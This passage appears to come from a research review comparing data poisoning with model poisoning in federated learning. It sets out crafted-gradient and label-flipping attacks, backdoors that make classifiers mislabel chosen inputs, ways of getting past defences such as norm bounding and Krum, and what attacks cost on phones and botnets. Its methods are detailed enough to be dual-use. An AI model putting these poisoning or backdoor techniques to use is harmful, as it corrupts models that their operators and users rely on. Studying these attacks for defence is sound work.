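All three crafted-gradient attacks kept the network from learning under plain averaging. With 1% of messages malicious, the best validation accuracy at any point in training was about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

Crafted images could also destroy the model's accuracy, but less reliably. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent and 1% poisoned data, the data version of the Little Is Enough attack made three of four runs diverge, even though every image had valid pixel values. Earlier data poisoning had reduced accuracy to chance only for convex models. At the same share, the data versions of gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack slowed training slightly at most.

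The failure is partly due to how long the malicious gradient has to be. If one message in 100 is malicious, its gradient must point opposite to the average honest gradient and be more than 99 times as long to reverse the overall average. A model poisoner can simply send a vector of that length, but a data poisoner has to find an image that produces it. Little Is Enough may have worked better because its objective measures distance to a faraway target, which directly rewards images with very long gradients.

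Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Switching to Adam protected the model from crafted images but not from crafted gradients. These are the best validation accuracies, in per cent, for the two versions of Little Is Enough under a plain average:

| Malicious share of messages | Crafted gradients | Crafted images | Passes needed to reach the best accuracy with crafted images |
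|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 67.1 | 4 |
| 1% | 10.2 | 66.3 | 6 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 66.3 | 7 |
| 10% | 10.1 | 65.7 | 10 |
| 20% | 10.2 | 62.1 | 22 |

With Adam, the data attack mostly slows training. At a 20% share, training takes more than five times as long and the model ends up five points worse. That could be expensive for a company training a large model, but the model is still far from useless.

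The table is good evidence that write access matters apart from knowledge and timing, since both attackers had the same knowledge and number of turns. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi attribute the data attack's different results under Adam and ordinary gradient descent to Adam's rescaling, which prevents training from diverging abruptly. This suggests that, with ordinary gradient descent, the images did their damage through a few very long steps rather than by steadily steering the model. If so, any limit on step length might have helped, although the team did not test norm bounding.

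The measured gap is an upper limit on the advantage of write access in this setting, because the data poisoner in these experiments first picks a gradient attack and then copies it. The copy can hardly do better than the original, but an attacker who searched directly for the most harmful images might do more damage.

### A robust rule, a different network and more realistic images

The team repeated the attacks with Multi-Krum set to tolerate 10% malicious messages. Gradients crafted with Little Is Enough still reduced the best accuracy to 41.7% when 1% of messages were malicious and to 15.0% when 5% were. Under gradient ascent or the orthogonal attack, the best accuracy stayed at 63% or higher at both percentages.

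The data versions of the attacks followed the same order. At shares of 1% and 5%, Multi-Krum accepted more than 90% of the images made with Little Is Enough and almost none of those made with the other two attacks. At 5%, the accepted images drastically reduced accuracy. But attacks did not always succeed when their images were accepted, and overall Multi-Krum made the model more robust while slightly reducing its accuracy.

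These tests probably overstate the attacker's power, because each message carries the gradient of a single image. In federated learning, a client's update usually reflects many images. Averaging over 50 independent images reduces the random spread between clients to about a seventh, which limits Little Is Enough because its changes must stay within that spread to go undetected. But real clients also differ because their owners photograph and type different things, which widens the spread again. The net effect on phones is therefore hard to guess.

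A small vision transformer trained with Adam was also vulnerable, but the attacker needed a larger share of the messages. The ranking of the attacks changed too. With enough poison, gradient ascent and the orthogonal attack made the model useless, while Little Is Enough only slowed training. Adam therefore doesn't always prevent the worst outcome, despite the earlier failure with it.

The attacks did the most damage when pixels could take any value, less when pixels had to be valid, and least when each poisoned image had to stay close to a real one. The paper's appendix shows the early images from one successful attack with valid pixels, and the attacker did not try to make them look like photographs. On a phone this may not matter, since nobody looks at the training data. A hospital that reviews its scans before training would be harder to fool. Keeping the best version of the model from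 earlier in training also limited the damage.

### Choosing which labels to flip

A data poisoner may have even less freedom than this. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) considers an attacker who cannot add or alter images and can change only a limited number of labels. Before every step, the attacker reads the model and the honest gradient, then picks new labels.

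The attacker wants to minimize the inner product between the combined gradient and the honest one. In softmax regression, the honest gradient has one row, Δ_c, for each class c. If Δ_c·x is positive for an image x, the next honest step will lower the score of class c on that image. The most harmful label for the image is the class with the largest Δ_c·x, because the honest step would lower that class's score the most.

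Suppose an image of a cat gives −0.3 for "cat", 0.5 for "dog" and 0.1 for "ship". The difference between "dog" and "cat" is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8, so relabelling the image as a dog reduces the agreement by 0.8 divided by the number of images in the batch. The attacker calculates this reduction for every image they control, then flips labels, starting with the largest reduction, until the budget runs out.

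El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that no other choice of flips within the budget does better on this measure. The proof is short because, under a plain average, each image adds an independent term to the inner product. The theorem covers softmax regression, one round at a time. The best choice for one round may be poor over the whole of training, and a low inner product is only a proxy for low accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks or robust aggregation rules, so the evidence for those is experimental.

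The team tested the rule on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using softmax regression and a two-layer network. It generally reduced accuracy more than flipping the same number of labels at random. Both attackers had the same write access and acted equally often, so the difference comes from using the model to choose labels. The comparison probably overstates the value of knowing the model, because an attacker who cannot see it could train a stand-in model and use that to choose labels, as Shejwalkar and colleagues did. The advantage over random flipping can also shrink when the images are not scaled to the same length, because a few images with large pixel values then dominate the ranking.

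### Many clients or many flips

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi describe the attacker's power with two numbers. The first, k, is the share of all the data whose labels the attacker could change. The second, b, is the share of those labels the attacker changes in a round. The product kb is the share of all labels that end up false.

For the same product of k (the share of images an attacker controls) and b (the share of those images they mislabel), a larger k usually did more harm than a larger b. The fullest results are for an easy task, telling handwritten zeros from ones. A larger k probably does more harm because it gives the attacker more images to choose from. In a batch of 1,600 images, an attacker with k = 5% and b = 100% must mislabel all 80 images they control to produce 80 false labels. With k = 50% and b = 10%, they can pick the 80 most damaging out of 800.

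This result favours an attacker who can reach many clients, but it doesn't mean that a given number of clients can do more damage. An attacker who already controls all the labels on a phone gains nothing from flipping fewer of them, except perhaps a lower risk of detection. In the second example, the attacker has to reach half the data to falsify 5% of the labels.

The distinction also matters for the paper's comparison with Little Is Enough. That comparison used the two-layer network, 100 clients with 16 images each, and either the median or the trimmed mean. Flipped labels did nearly as much damage as crafted gradients under both rules. But the paper set the share of false labels equal to the share of malicious clients. At 10%, the model poisoner controls 10 of the 100 clients, while the label flipper controls the equivalent of 10 if they flip every label they can, or 20 if they flip half.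 Comparing the attacks at equal numbers of clients would be fairer and could show a larger difference in damage.

The defence was also weaker than it could have been. The trimmed mean removed the highest 10% and lowest 10% of values, while the share of malicious clients in the experiments ranged from 5% to 45%. When that share exceeded 10%, the server removed fewer values from each end than there were attackers.

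False labels barely changed the length of the attacker's gradients, which averaged between 1.000 and 1.028 times the honest length. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi conclude that defences based on length alone would not catch the attack. Such defences might work better with more accurate models than these, because a false label's gradient stands out by its length only once the model classifies the image confidently.

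The experiments are also limited to clients that draw their images from the same mixture and an attacker who sees the model and the honest gradient in full. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi expect attacks to be easier when clients' data differ, which would make the even split a conservative choice, but they did not test this. Their results show that an attacker who knows the model's exact current state can achieve a surprising amount with false labels alone.

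### Poison for every batch, every round or the whole of training

In these two papers, equal timing means that each client contributes one gradient, the server updates the model, and the attacker sees the new model before choosing again. In federated learning on phones, a client normally takes many training steps before it reports to the server. For example, a phone with 200 phrases, in batches of 10, takes 100 steps over five passes, and its local model changes at each step.

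To copy Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi's method exactly, an attacker on that phone would have to read the local model after each batch and replace the examples before the next, which means interfering with the phone's memory while the training software runs. An attacker who can do that could probably change the update too. A more plausible attacker reads the global model at the start of a round, prepares one poisoned dataset, and lets the software shuffle the examples and run all 100 steps.

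An attacker who designs poisoned data for the model at the start of a round faces a trade-off. If the local training steps are small, the model hardly changes during the round and the poison stays effective, but the resulting update is small. Larger or more numerous steps produce a larger update, but they also move the local model further from the one the poison was designed for. The poison also becomes less effective as the model learns the false examples.

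In principle, the attacker could simulate the whole round and choose examples for their effect on the final update. The computation required grows quickly, because the attacker must trace the effect of each change to an example through all the steps that follow. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimates that an earlier method, which traced the effect through only two steps but used 24 models, took as much computation as nearly 9,000 ordinary passes of training.

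Geiping and colleagues wanted poison that would work throughout training without being updated. Ideally, its gradient would match a harmful gradient at every stage of training, but they considered this infeasible because gradients change so much in size between the early and late stages. They therefore matched only the gradient's direction, and only for one model they had trained in advance on clean data. This took about as much computation as one pass of training.

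In one experiment, slightly altering 0.1% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, made newly trained networks misclassify one chosen picture. The attacker did not know the networks' starting parameters or the order of the images. So poison made once, without knowledge of the current model, can be effective when the attacker wants one specific mistake.

Lowering accuracy on everything is harder because training on the remaining clean data works against the attacker at every step and on every class. Lu and colleagues describe existing data attacks with this goal as relatively ineffective against modern architectures. The success of Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi's attack suggests that adapting the poison at every step overcomes much of this disadvantage, at least with ordinary gradient descent. It is unknown how successful the attack would be if the attacker could adapt only once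 per round, which is the case that matters most for phones.

### Who can read the model but not change the code

The experiments with equal knowledge help show what causes the damage, even if no real attacker fits them. Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss the attacker who reads the model but only poisons data, because reading the model during training requires breaking into the device, and anyone with that access would choose the stronger attack. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi largely agree that this attacker is unrealistic at present, calling their own assumptions "an impractical threat model for now".

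The dismissal depends on clients using a different model from the one in training. Shejwalkar and colleagues say this holds for both phones and institutions. That seems safe for a phone keyboard but is less convincing for a group of hospitals that share a model so that each can use it. A hospital staff member might be able to run the latest version and enter patient records without access to the training software.

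El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest other possible attackers, such as someone who tampers with a labelling tool, an employee at a data supplier, or a group of paid annotators. All of them could change labels without access to the training code. These examples explain the attacker's limited write access better than they explain the attacker's knowledge of the model, since an annotator does not normally receive the model's parameters, let alone the gradient for each batch. The paper's best example is probably collaborative training in which participants receive a version of the global model in return for their data but may never have access to the code.

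Even these attackers would usually see a new model only once per round or once per release. An attacker who cannot see the current model can use a surrogate, a model of their own that stands in for it. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest training the surrogate on the data the attacker controls and using it to choose the flips. They expect this to make the attack somewhat less effective, but they did not test it.

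*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who uses a surrogate model to predict what other clients are about to do. The clients keep adapting a shared model to new, unlabelled data while using it. For example, a camera might adjust its image classifier to fog and share the adjustment with other cameras. Because the model in use is also the one being trained, any participant can read it.

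The attacker averages the changes between the last few global models and, much as in the counter-gradient attack, subtracts their own estimated contribution to guess what the other clients will contribute next. They add this guess and a planned malicious update to the current model to predict the next one. When the real model arrives, they compare its outputs with the predicted model's and correct the prediction method for the following round. They use the predicted model to make small changes to their input images, keeping the network's internal activations close to those for clean images so that the poison looks ordinary and affects other clients too.

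Iftee and colleagues tested this with ten clients, five of them malicious, and poisoned half of each malicious client's images. The system used plain federated averaging, and the honest clients adapted with Tent, a common method. The honest clients' accuracy fell from 81.2% to 78.0% on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, and from 68.1% to 55.2% on a similar dataset with 100 classes. These losses are modest for an attacker who controls half the clients, particularly on the first dataset.

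The attack was only slightly weaker when the attacker used the surrogate instead of direct access to the model's parameters. On the first dataset, average accuracy across all clients was 76.7% with the surrogate and 76.3% with direct access. On the second, it was 55.6% with the surrogate and 55.4% with direct access. Iftee and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that direct access consistently made attacks stronger. For example, one older attack reduced accuracy on the first dataset to 75.2% with the surrogate, but only to 77.7% with direct access.

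Guessing other clients' contributions may therefore be nearly as good as knowing them, at least when ten clients take part regularly and their average contribution changes slowly. The result is weaker evidence about an attacker who cannot see the model, because the surrogate starts from the real global model each time. Iftee and colleagues also give the attacker control of local training, and the attacker limits the length of the update before uploading it. The unaltered software would not do this, so the attack is not pure data poisoning.

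## Whether backdoors need control of the update

Honest clients' training counteracts an attack meant to lower a model's accuracy on everything, but it counteracts a backdoor on rare inputs much less. Suppose the attacker wants an image classifier to label one airline's planes as trucks. If no honest client has photographs of those planes, no honest client trains the model to label them correctly. The attacker can also give the photographs, labeled "truck", to the unaltered training software, which then computes an update that makes that label more likely, so there is no need to search for images that reproduce a crafted update vector.

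A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether honest training resists the backdoor. Suppose the server averages ten clients a round, the attacker takes part in one round in ten, and each poisoned update would on its own raise the model's score for "truck" by 1. Averaging cuts that to 0.1. If honest training doesn't reverse the shift, 50 attacks over 500 rounds raise the score by 5, which is probably enough to change the model's answer. But if honest training removes a tenth of the accumulated shift every round, only 35% of each increase remains ten rounds later, and the score never rises more than about 0.15 above its starting point. A model poisoner can overcome that resistance by multiplying its update, which a data poisoner mostly can't do.

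Shejwalkar and colleagues concede that label flipping can plant backdoors despite strong defences. They write that it has no effect on general accuracy even in an undefended system, but their own results include accuracy losses of up to 5 points.

### Mislabelling a whole class

Data poisoning is harder when honest clients have many correctly labelled examples of the target. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) split each of two image datasets evenly among 50 participants. The server picked five participants per round for 200 rounds and combined their updates with a plain average. Malicious participants relabelled every image of one class, for example all dogs as cats, but did not change the training software. The attack covers a whole class, so it isn't a backdoor on rare inputs, but it still targets chosen inputs and is meant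 to leave the rest unaffected.

The table shows how far the final model's recall on the attacked class fell, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| Malicious participants | Dogs labelled as cats (CIFAR-10) | Shirts labelled as T-shirts (Fashion-MNIST) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | −1 |
| 4% | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 9.8 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 19.9 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 39.0 |

With 40% of participants malicious, the CIFAR-10 model recognised no dogs, yet its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. The attack was selective, but it needed a far larger share of malicious participants than is plausible in federated learning on phones.

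The damage also wore off quickly. When the malicious participants stopped after round 75, the final model was as good as an unattacked one, though a few CIFAR-10 runs took 50 to 100 extra rounds to recover. When they started after round 75, the outcome depended mostly on who took part at the end. The final model recognised 57.5% of dog images if the last round included a malicious participant and 73.1% if it didn't. Each honest participant held about 100 correctly labelled dog images, so even one round without malicious participants could repair much of the damage.

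A data poisoner can influence when their phones take part in training without modifying the software. Gboard trains only on phones that are charging and on Wi-Fi, and Tolpegin and colleagues point out that an attacker can keep phones plugged in at hours when honest owners are using theirs. They simulated this by making malicious participants more likely to be picked late in training. With at least 10% of participants malicious, the loss could exceed 20 points. Below 10%, the extra availability made little difference because there were too few malicious participants to fill the rounds.

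### What a length limit takes away

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) studied how much attackers who control the update can achieve when the server limits the update's length. The experiments used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round, and the attacker wanted the model to classify 7s written by certain people as 1s. Unlike in earlier backdoor tests, where only the attacker had the targeted inputs, honest clients could also hold them, with the correct labels.

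One attacker trained a backdoored model without constraints, then multiplied the update so that it would replace the global model. The other knew the server's limit on the length of an update. When the limit was 3, this attacker kept the update no longer than 0.1 during training, then multiplied it by 30, to a length of at most 3, to cancel the averaging over 30 clients.

With an attacker in every round, equivalent to 3.3% of all clients being malicious, limiting the length of each update to 3 stopped the planned attack and barely affected accuracy on ordinary digits. A limit of 5 was too loose to stop it, though adding a little random noise to the model helped. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. Both kinds of attack also weakened when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious, and backdoors that covered more people's handwriting were harder to plant.

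Neither attacker was a data poisoner, but the result helps compare data poisoning with model poisoning. Under a limit of 3, a model poisoner's update can be only slightly longer than many honest ones, and a data poisoner can produce an update of that length by ordinary training on enough mislabelled examples. Since the model poisoner can no longer gain by multiplying its update, its remaining advantage is that it can choose the update's direction. Sun and colleagues' attacker may not have used this advantage well. Sun and colleagues note that an attacker could search directly for the worst update of the permitted length, or plan over several rounds.

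### The same backdoor with and without control of the update

The most direct comparison is in *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020), which tests backdoors on edge cases, inputs that a good model would normally classify correctly but that rarely appear in the training data. The backdoors were meant to make CIFAR-10 classifiers label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, a sentiment classifier label positive tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative, and a digit classifier label 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as 1s.

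Three attackers tried to plant each backdoor:

- The data poisoner trained on a mixture of edge cases and ordinary examples, with the same software, learning rate and number of passes as everyone else.
- The second attacker rewrote the training procedure so that it regularly pulled the local model back to within a fixed distance of the global one. This keeps the update short while still fitting the backdoor.
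- The third did the same within a much smaller distance and then multiplied the update, as in model replacement.

Each attacker took part in one round in ten. All three got their backdoors past norm bounding and past a rule that uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. These two defences slowed the data poisoner, but it overcame them by participating repeatedly. Control of the update did help against Krum and Multi-Krum, however.

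Wang and colleagues also tested whether backdoors survive because honest clients have no data that contradicts them. They gave some honest clients the same edge cases with correct labels, so that the attacker held all, half or a tenth of the edge cases. In all five tasks, the attack weakened as honest clients held more. It was still fairly strong when they held half, so a backdoor can work even if honest clients have some of the same inputs.

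The proportion of edge cases in the attacker's dataset also mattered. When it was too low, the backdoor was weak, and Wang and colleagues think this is why data poisoning had seemed so ineffective in earlier backdoor experiments. This is consistent with the baseline of Bhagoji and colleagues, who mixed their mislabelled sandals into a full set of genuine images. Using only edge cases was not reliably better, and it produced larger updates that were easier to detect.

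Several features of the experiments favour the attacker. Training started from a model that was already fairly accurate (77.7% on CIFAR-10), so honest updates were probably small. In the plane and tweet tasks, with ten clients a round, one attack every ten rounds amounts to 1% of all updates, ten times Shejwalkar and colleagues' upper limit for data poisoning. Other runs had as few as one attack every 100 rounds, which would match that limit. Wang and colleagues report that even infrequent attacks gradually planted the backdoor if training continued long enough.

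The data poisoner may also have had more than a one-in-ten share of the influence, because the paper's averaging formula weights clients by how many examples they hold. An honest CIFAR-10 client had 250 images on average, and the team had 784 training images of the planes, counting rotated copies. A client that used all 784 would have had at least a quarter of the weight in a typical round. This weighting partly restores the multiplication of the attacker's update that norm bounding prevents.

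### Why a small change can be enough

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect backdoors to fit inside short updates. Many networks make mistakes when someone changes an input very slightly, and researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Suppose a change of length at most ε would already make the model misclassify each of m chosen inputs. Under the theorem's conditions, there is then a change to a single layer that misclassifies the original, unchanged inputs and leaves the outputs on all other training data exactly as they were. The length of that change is at most

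ε√m / ρ

Here ρ measures how distinct the examples are at the layer, and it is small when some of them are nearly redundant. The bound is lowest when the attacker targets few inputs, the model is easily fooled on them, and they don't resemble the honest data.

The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. ρ is above zero only if the layer receives at least as many numbers per example as there are examples in the whole training set, which is 50,000 for CIFAR-10. The theorem also proves only that a nearby backdoored model exists, not that ordinary training on poisoned data will find it, so it is little help in comparing the two attackers. The experiments are consistent with the theorem, since backdoors were easier to plant in wider networks than in narrow ones. Shrinking the model is a weak defence, though, because small models are also worse at their normal task.

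### A data-only attack from 2026

*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compares data poisoning with a model poisoning attack on the same tasks. The tasks are meant to reflect industrial inspection and use images of steel defects, power-line faults and material textures. The attacker picks a source class and a target class, such as two kinds of defect, and wants the model to classify images of the first as the second.

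The attacker makes the poisoned images with a conditional generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. A generator draws an image for a given label, and a discriminator classifies whether the image and label belong together. Liu and colleagues train the discriminator to accept real source-class images paired with the target label. The generator therefore learns to draw source-class images when given the target label, and its output already has the false label. After very long training, the images look just like real source-class images, so the method becomes plain label flipping and succeeds less often.

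There were 20 clients, eight of them malicious, and the server averaged ten per round. From round 50 to round 200 the malicious clients trained only on poisoned images. Success here means the share of source-class test images that the final model assigned to the target class. These are averages over the three datasets, in per cent:

| | Attack success | Accuracy on the normal task |
|---|---|---|
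| No attack | – | 94.0 |
| PoiCGAN | 84.0 | 85.1 |
| Three older attacks | 53 to 68 | below 74 |

The older attacks were Tolpegin and colleagues' label flipping, Bhagoji and colleagues' model poisoning, and a third method that chooses its target class by how easily the model confuses it with the source. So PoiCGAN, a data-only attack, beat one that controls the update, both in success and in stealth. A model poisoner could run PoiCGAN and send the resulting update, so data poisoning can't be stronger in general. The model poisoning attack was a weak baseline because Bhagoji and colleagues designed it to misclassify individual images, and here it had to change the answer for an entire class.

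Liu and colleagues' test of PoiCGAN shows more directly what control of the update adds. They multiplied the malicious updates before sending them, which goes beyond data poisoning. On the steel images the attack succeeded more often, but normal accuracy dropped so much that they recommend not multiplying. Their recommendation is plausible when 40% of clients are malicious, because the attackers already supply about four of the ten updates in each round and hardly need amplification. The source class was also one of only four to six classes, so honest clients had plenty of correct examples of it. The results are closer to those of Tolpegin and colleagues' experiment with dogs and cats than to a backdoor on rare inputs, and they don't show that a small group of data poisoners could do the same.

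### What control of the update still buys

There is good evidence that a model poisoner needs fewer clients than a data poisoner when the server uses a plain average. On word prediction, Bagdasaryan and colleagues' data poisoner needed at least 50 times as many clients as their model poisoner. The evidence is much weaker under norm bounding. Wang and colleagues gave their attackers equal numbers of turns, so their results show that a data poisoner can succeed with the same number of turns as a model poisoner, but not the fewest turns either needs.

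Control of the update can also make a backdoor take hold sooner and last longer. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) observe in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* that most attackers optimise the backdoor for the current round and ignore what honest clients will do to it afterwards. Their attacker simulates several future rounds (nine steps ahead on CIFAR-10), using its own clean data in place of other clients' data. It then works backwards through the simulation to find an update whose effect will survive those rounds.

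The server used norm bounding and picked ten clients a round for 2,000 rounds. The attacker got 50 or 100 turns at random points in the first 500 rounds and none after that. The comparison attack trained on the backdoor data in the usual way and stretched the update to the limit. The table gives average backdoor accuracy after the last attack, in per cent, over five runs:

| Backdoor | Usual attack | Planning ahead |
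|---|---|---|
| Images with a small added pattern, labelled as ships | 47.6 | 73.8 |
| "pasta from Astoria is" completed with "delicious" | 11.0 | 31.3 |
| Positive tweets about Lanthimos, labelled as negative | 26.9 | 29.9 |

Both attackers control the update, but the usual attack approximates data poisoning fairly well. Someone who trained the honest software on enough backdoor data would send a similar update, and the server would shorten it to the same limit. The difference between the columns therefore shows roughly how much choosing the update's direction adds under norm bounding, which is a lot for the first two backdoors. Wen and colleagues did not test whether poisoned data could reproduce the planned updates, so a data poisoner who can read the model might be able to gain some of that advantage.

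The gain was smallest for the tweets, which are Wang and colleagues' edge cases. Honest clients may do little to overwrite a backdoor on rare inputs, so an attacker has less to gain from planning around those clients. But neither attack lasted well on this task, even though the inputs were rare. Even if honest clients never mention Lanthimos, they do use the positive words in those tweets, and training on those words could gradually undo the backdoor.

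The clearest advantage of controlling the update is in getting past rules that reject unusual updates. In Wang and colleagues' image task, Krum and Multi-Krum stopped the data poisoner, because training on odd images with false labels moved the local model too far from the others. In the tweet task, Krum rejected the poisoned updates but Multi-Krum let them through. Attackers who rewrote the training procedure got past both rules on both tasks, because they could choose how far their model moved. They had to tune that distance, since one that worked against norm bounding was too large for Krum, and shrinking it as training went on helped to hide the attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite this paper in their concession, which overstates what data poisoning can do here. Label flipping defeated norm bounding, the defence they recommend, but on images it failed against Multi-Krum, which they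 also tested.

A data poisoner can also make malicious updates harder to detect. Tolpegin and colleagues found that label flippers' updates formed a separate cluster even when only 2% of participants were malicious, if the server looked only at the parameters that feed the attacked class. PoiCGAN's generated images brought malicious models much closer to honest ones. On the power-line images, after a reduction to two dimensions similar to Tolpegin's, the centres of the two groups were less than a fifth as far apart as with label flipping. Against defences, PoiCGAN still succeeded 67% of the time on average, compared with 16% to 30% for the older attacks. Krum was one of those defences, but its guarantee needs at least 11 clients in a round with four attackers, and the server picked ten.

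Krum worked against the data poisoner, but it also excluded some honest clients. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected an update from any of them. Multi-Krum selected their updates only occasionally, when several of the ten happened to be in the same round.

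## How hard it is to alter the training code on a real client

In their cost argument, Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that an attacker can change a client's training data much more easily than its training code. On a phone, whether this is true depends on which software the attacker has compromised and whether the server checks the phone before accepting its update.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists data poisoning and model poisoning separately in its attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Each has its own entry among attacks that make a model useless. Among attacks that cause particular wrong answers, model poisoning has one entry and data poisoning has several, including backdoors and clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker leaves the labels correct. Model poisoning also appears under supply-chain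 attacks, so NIST's term covers more than updates from a malicious client. NIST declines to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the application, so a provider has to work out for itself which attackers it faces.

### Data and code on the phone

In the system that Bonawitz and colleagues describe, the app owns the example store and passes examples to the training software, called the FL runtime, through a programming interface. The runtime can sit inside the app that collects the data or in a separate service that another app hosts. Developers can switch between the two with few code changes, but the choice greatly affects what an attacker can alter. Android runs each app in its own sandbox, so malicious code inside a keyboard app can normally change the keyboard's data but not another app's memory. That code can overwrite the model update if the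 runtime sits inside the keyboard app, but can only give it false examples if the runtime is a separate service.

Google wants phones to take part anonymously, so the server can't ask for a user account. Instead, it relies on remote attestation, in which a device reports what software it is running in a form that is hard to forge. Bonawitz and colleagues write that this check helps to ensure that only genuine devices and apps take part, and that it gives "some protection" against compromised devices. It does not protect against a content farm, because the farm's phones and apps are genuine.

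Anonymity also makes it harder to limit how often a phone takes part. The server suggests when a phone should reconnect, and the phone's software tries to comply. In Gboard's older system, a phone training the English model had to wait six days between contributions. Daly and colleagues calculated the maximum of eight turns in 5,000 rounds from that waiting period and the times at which rounds finished, which suggests that the phone's software enforced the wait. If so, the maximum holds only for unaltered software, and an attacker who controls the code could reconnect more often. The attacker still might not get a turn each time. When Google trained a Japanese model over 38 days, 20.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones never received a task.

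### What each route gives the attacker

The table lists the main ways into a client, roughly from least to most power. The last column applies to Gboard's newer system.

| Route | If the client computes the update | If the server trains on uploaded data |
|---|---|---|
| Using the genuine app dishonestly | False data | False data |
| Automating the input or deceiving a sensor | False data, in larger amounts | False data, in larger amounts |
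| Malicious code in the app or one of its libraries | False data, and the update if the runtime is in the same app | Probably any record the server's program can read |
| Owning a modified phone | The update, on one phone | Any record the program can read |
| Malware with system privileges | The update, on every infected phone | Any record the program can read |
| Insider at a hospital or bank | False data for a clerk, the update for whoever runs the training software | Not applicable |

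A dishonest user who poisons the data only by typing needs no technical skill and passes every device check. The main limits on this attack are typing speed and the size of the example store. Bonawitz and colleagues recommend that apps cap the store's size and delete old examples, mainly to save space. The user can't get around that cap by typing, and has to keep typing as old phrases expire.

Deceiving a sensor is hard to prevent. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* suggests that a phone might one day attest that it computed an update correctly from pictures taken by its own camera. That would stop an attacker from using doctored files copied into the phone's storage, but the attacker could still point the camera at a doctored print.

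Apps often include other companies' code, and some developers take money to include it. According to the FBI's *Evading Residential Proxy Networks* (2026), proxy companies pay app developers for every download of an app that contains their software kit, which then routes strangers' internet traffic through the user's phone. The developer of a small app might accept such an offer, though the makers of a major keyboard are unlikely to. A few malicious clients also have the most influence in small federations.

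A phone's owner can modify anything on it, but only one phone at a time, and the modified phone may fail attestation. Malware with system privileges gives an attacker similar control over many phones without their owners' knowledge. Intercepting a phone's traffic is less useful than either, because the phone encrypts everything it sends.

Staff at hospitals and banks differ in what they can alter. Someone who enters patient records can falsify data, while an administrator who installs the training software can replace the model update. Attestation of phones and keyboard apps doesn't protect against such an administrator, so the other members of the federation have to trust that person or verify the training some other way.

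### Do data poisoners really reach more clients?

The proposed ceilings allow a data poisoner ten times as many clients as a model poisoner, on the grounds that poisoning data requires no break-in. That is true of phones held by the attacker and their accomplices but doubtful for strangers' phones. The sandbox that protects the keyboard's code also protects its stored training examples, so malware usually has to defeat the same barrier to falsify either. Exceptions include malicious code in an app whose training runtime is outside the app, and perhaps a malicious app that the user has allowed to operate the screen.

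For a keyboard with a billion users, the 0.1% ceiling for data poisoning means a million phones. To reach it, an attacker would need a million cooperative users, automated input on a very large scale, or malware on other people's phones. Such malware could generally alter the updates too, so the tenfold ratio seems most plausible for small groups of dishonest users and least plausible for botnets.

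Many models also have far fewer than a billion phones available for training. Google trains Gboard's models by language, and the Japanese run drew on 35.5 million available phones. An attacker who wanted 0.01% of those would need 3,550 phones, which would cost about $89,000 at the $25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume. The same share of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. The $89,000 is far from the full price, because the attacker would still need engineers and a way past attestation, but the price of the phones alone would not deter a determined company or government.

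### Ten million infected devices

In 2025 Google sued the unnamed operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of Android devices. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025), the operators had infected more than ten million devices. That is equivalent to 1% of Gboard's installations, a hundred times the proposed ceiling on realistic model poisoning, so criminals can evidently take over more devices than the ceiling allows for.

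Criminals have also found a cheaper way to control devices than buying phones. According to the FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025), they install malware before the customer buys the device, or infect it during set-up when it downloads apps it needs. The victims pay for the hardware, so any estimate of an attacker's costs that starts from the retail price of a phone is less reliable.

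Most of these devices would be useless for attacking a phone keyboard, however, because people type little on them. The FBI lists TV streaming boxes, projectors, digital picture frames and car entertainment systems. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) describes the infected devices as uncertified and without Google's security protections, so a server that admits only genuine, certified phones should reject them. A federation that trained on smart TVs, or that skipped the device check, would be much more exposed.

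Customers also can't necessarily buy control of the infected devices, however large the botnet is. The court found that the operators sell access to the devices so that others can use the devices' internet addresses. Renting an address doesn't give the customer control of the device's software, although the court warned that the operators could also sell access to the botnet for other attacks. Rented addresses would be more useful for running fake clients, since each could appear to connect from a different home. The FBI's 2026 notice lists creating fake accounts as one use of such proxies. Each fake client would still have to pass attestation if the server requires it.

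The operators had privileged access to millions of devices and used it for advertising fraud and proxy sales, as Shejwalkar and colleagues predicted of criminals who want money. This supports one part of the cost argument, but it doesn't show what attackers with other motives would do.

### Tablets that left the factory with a backdoor

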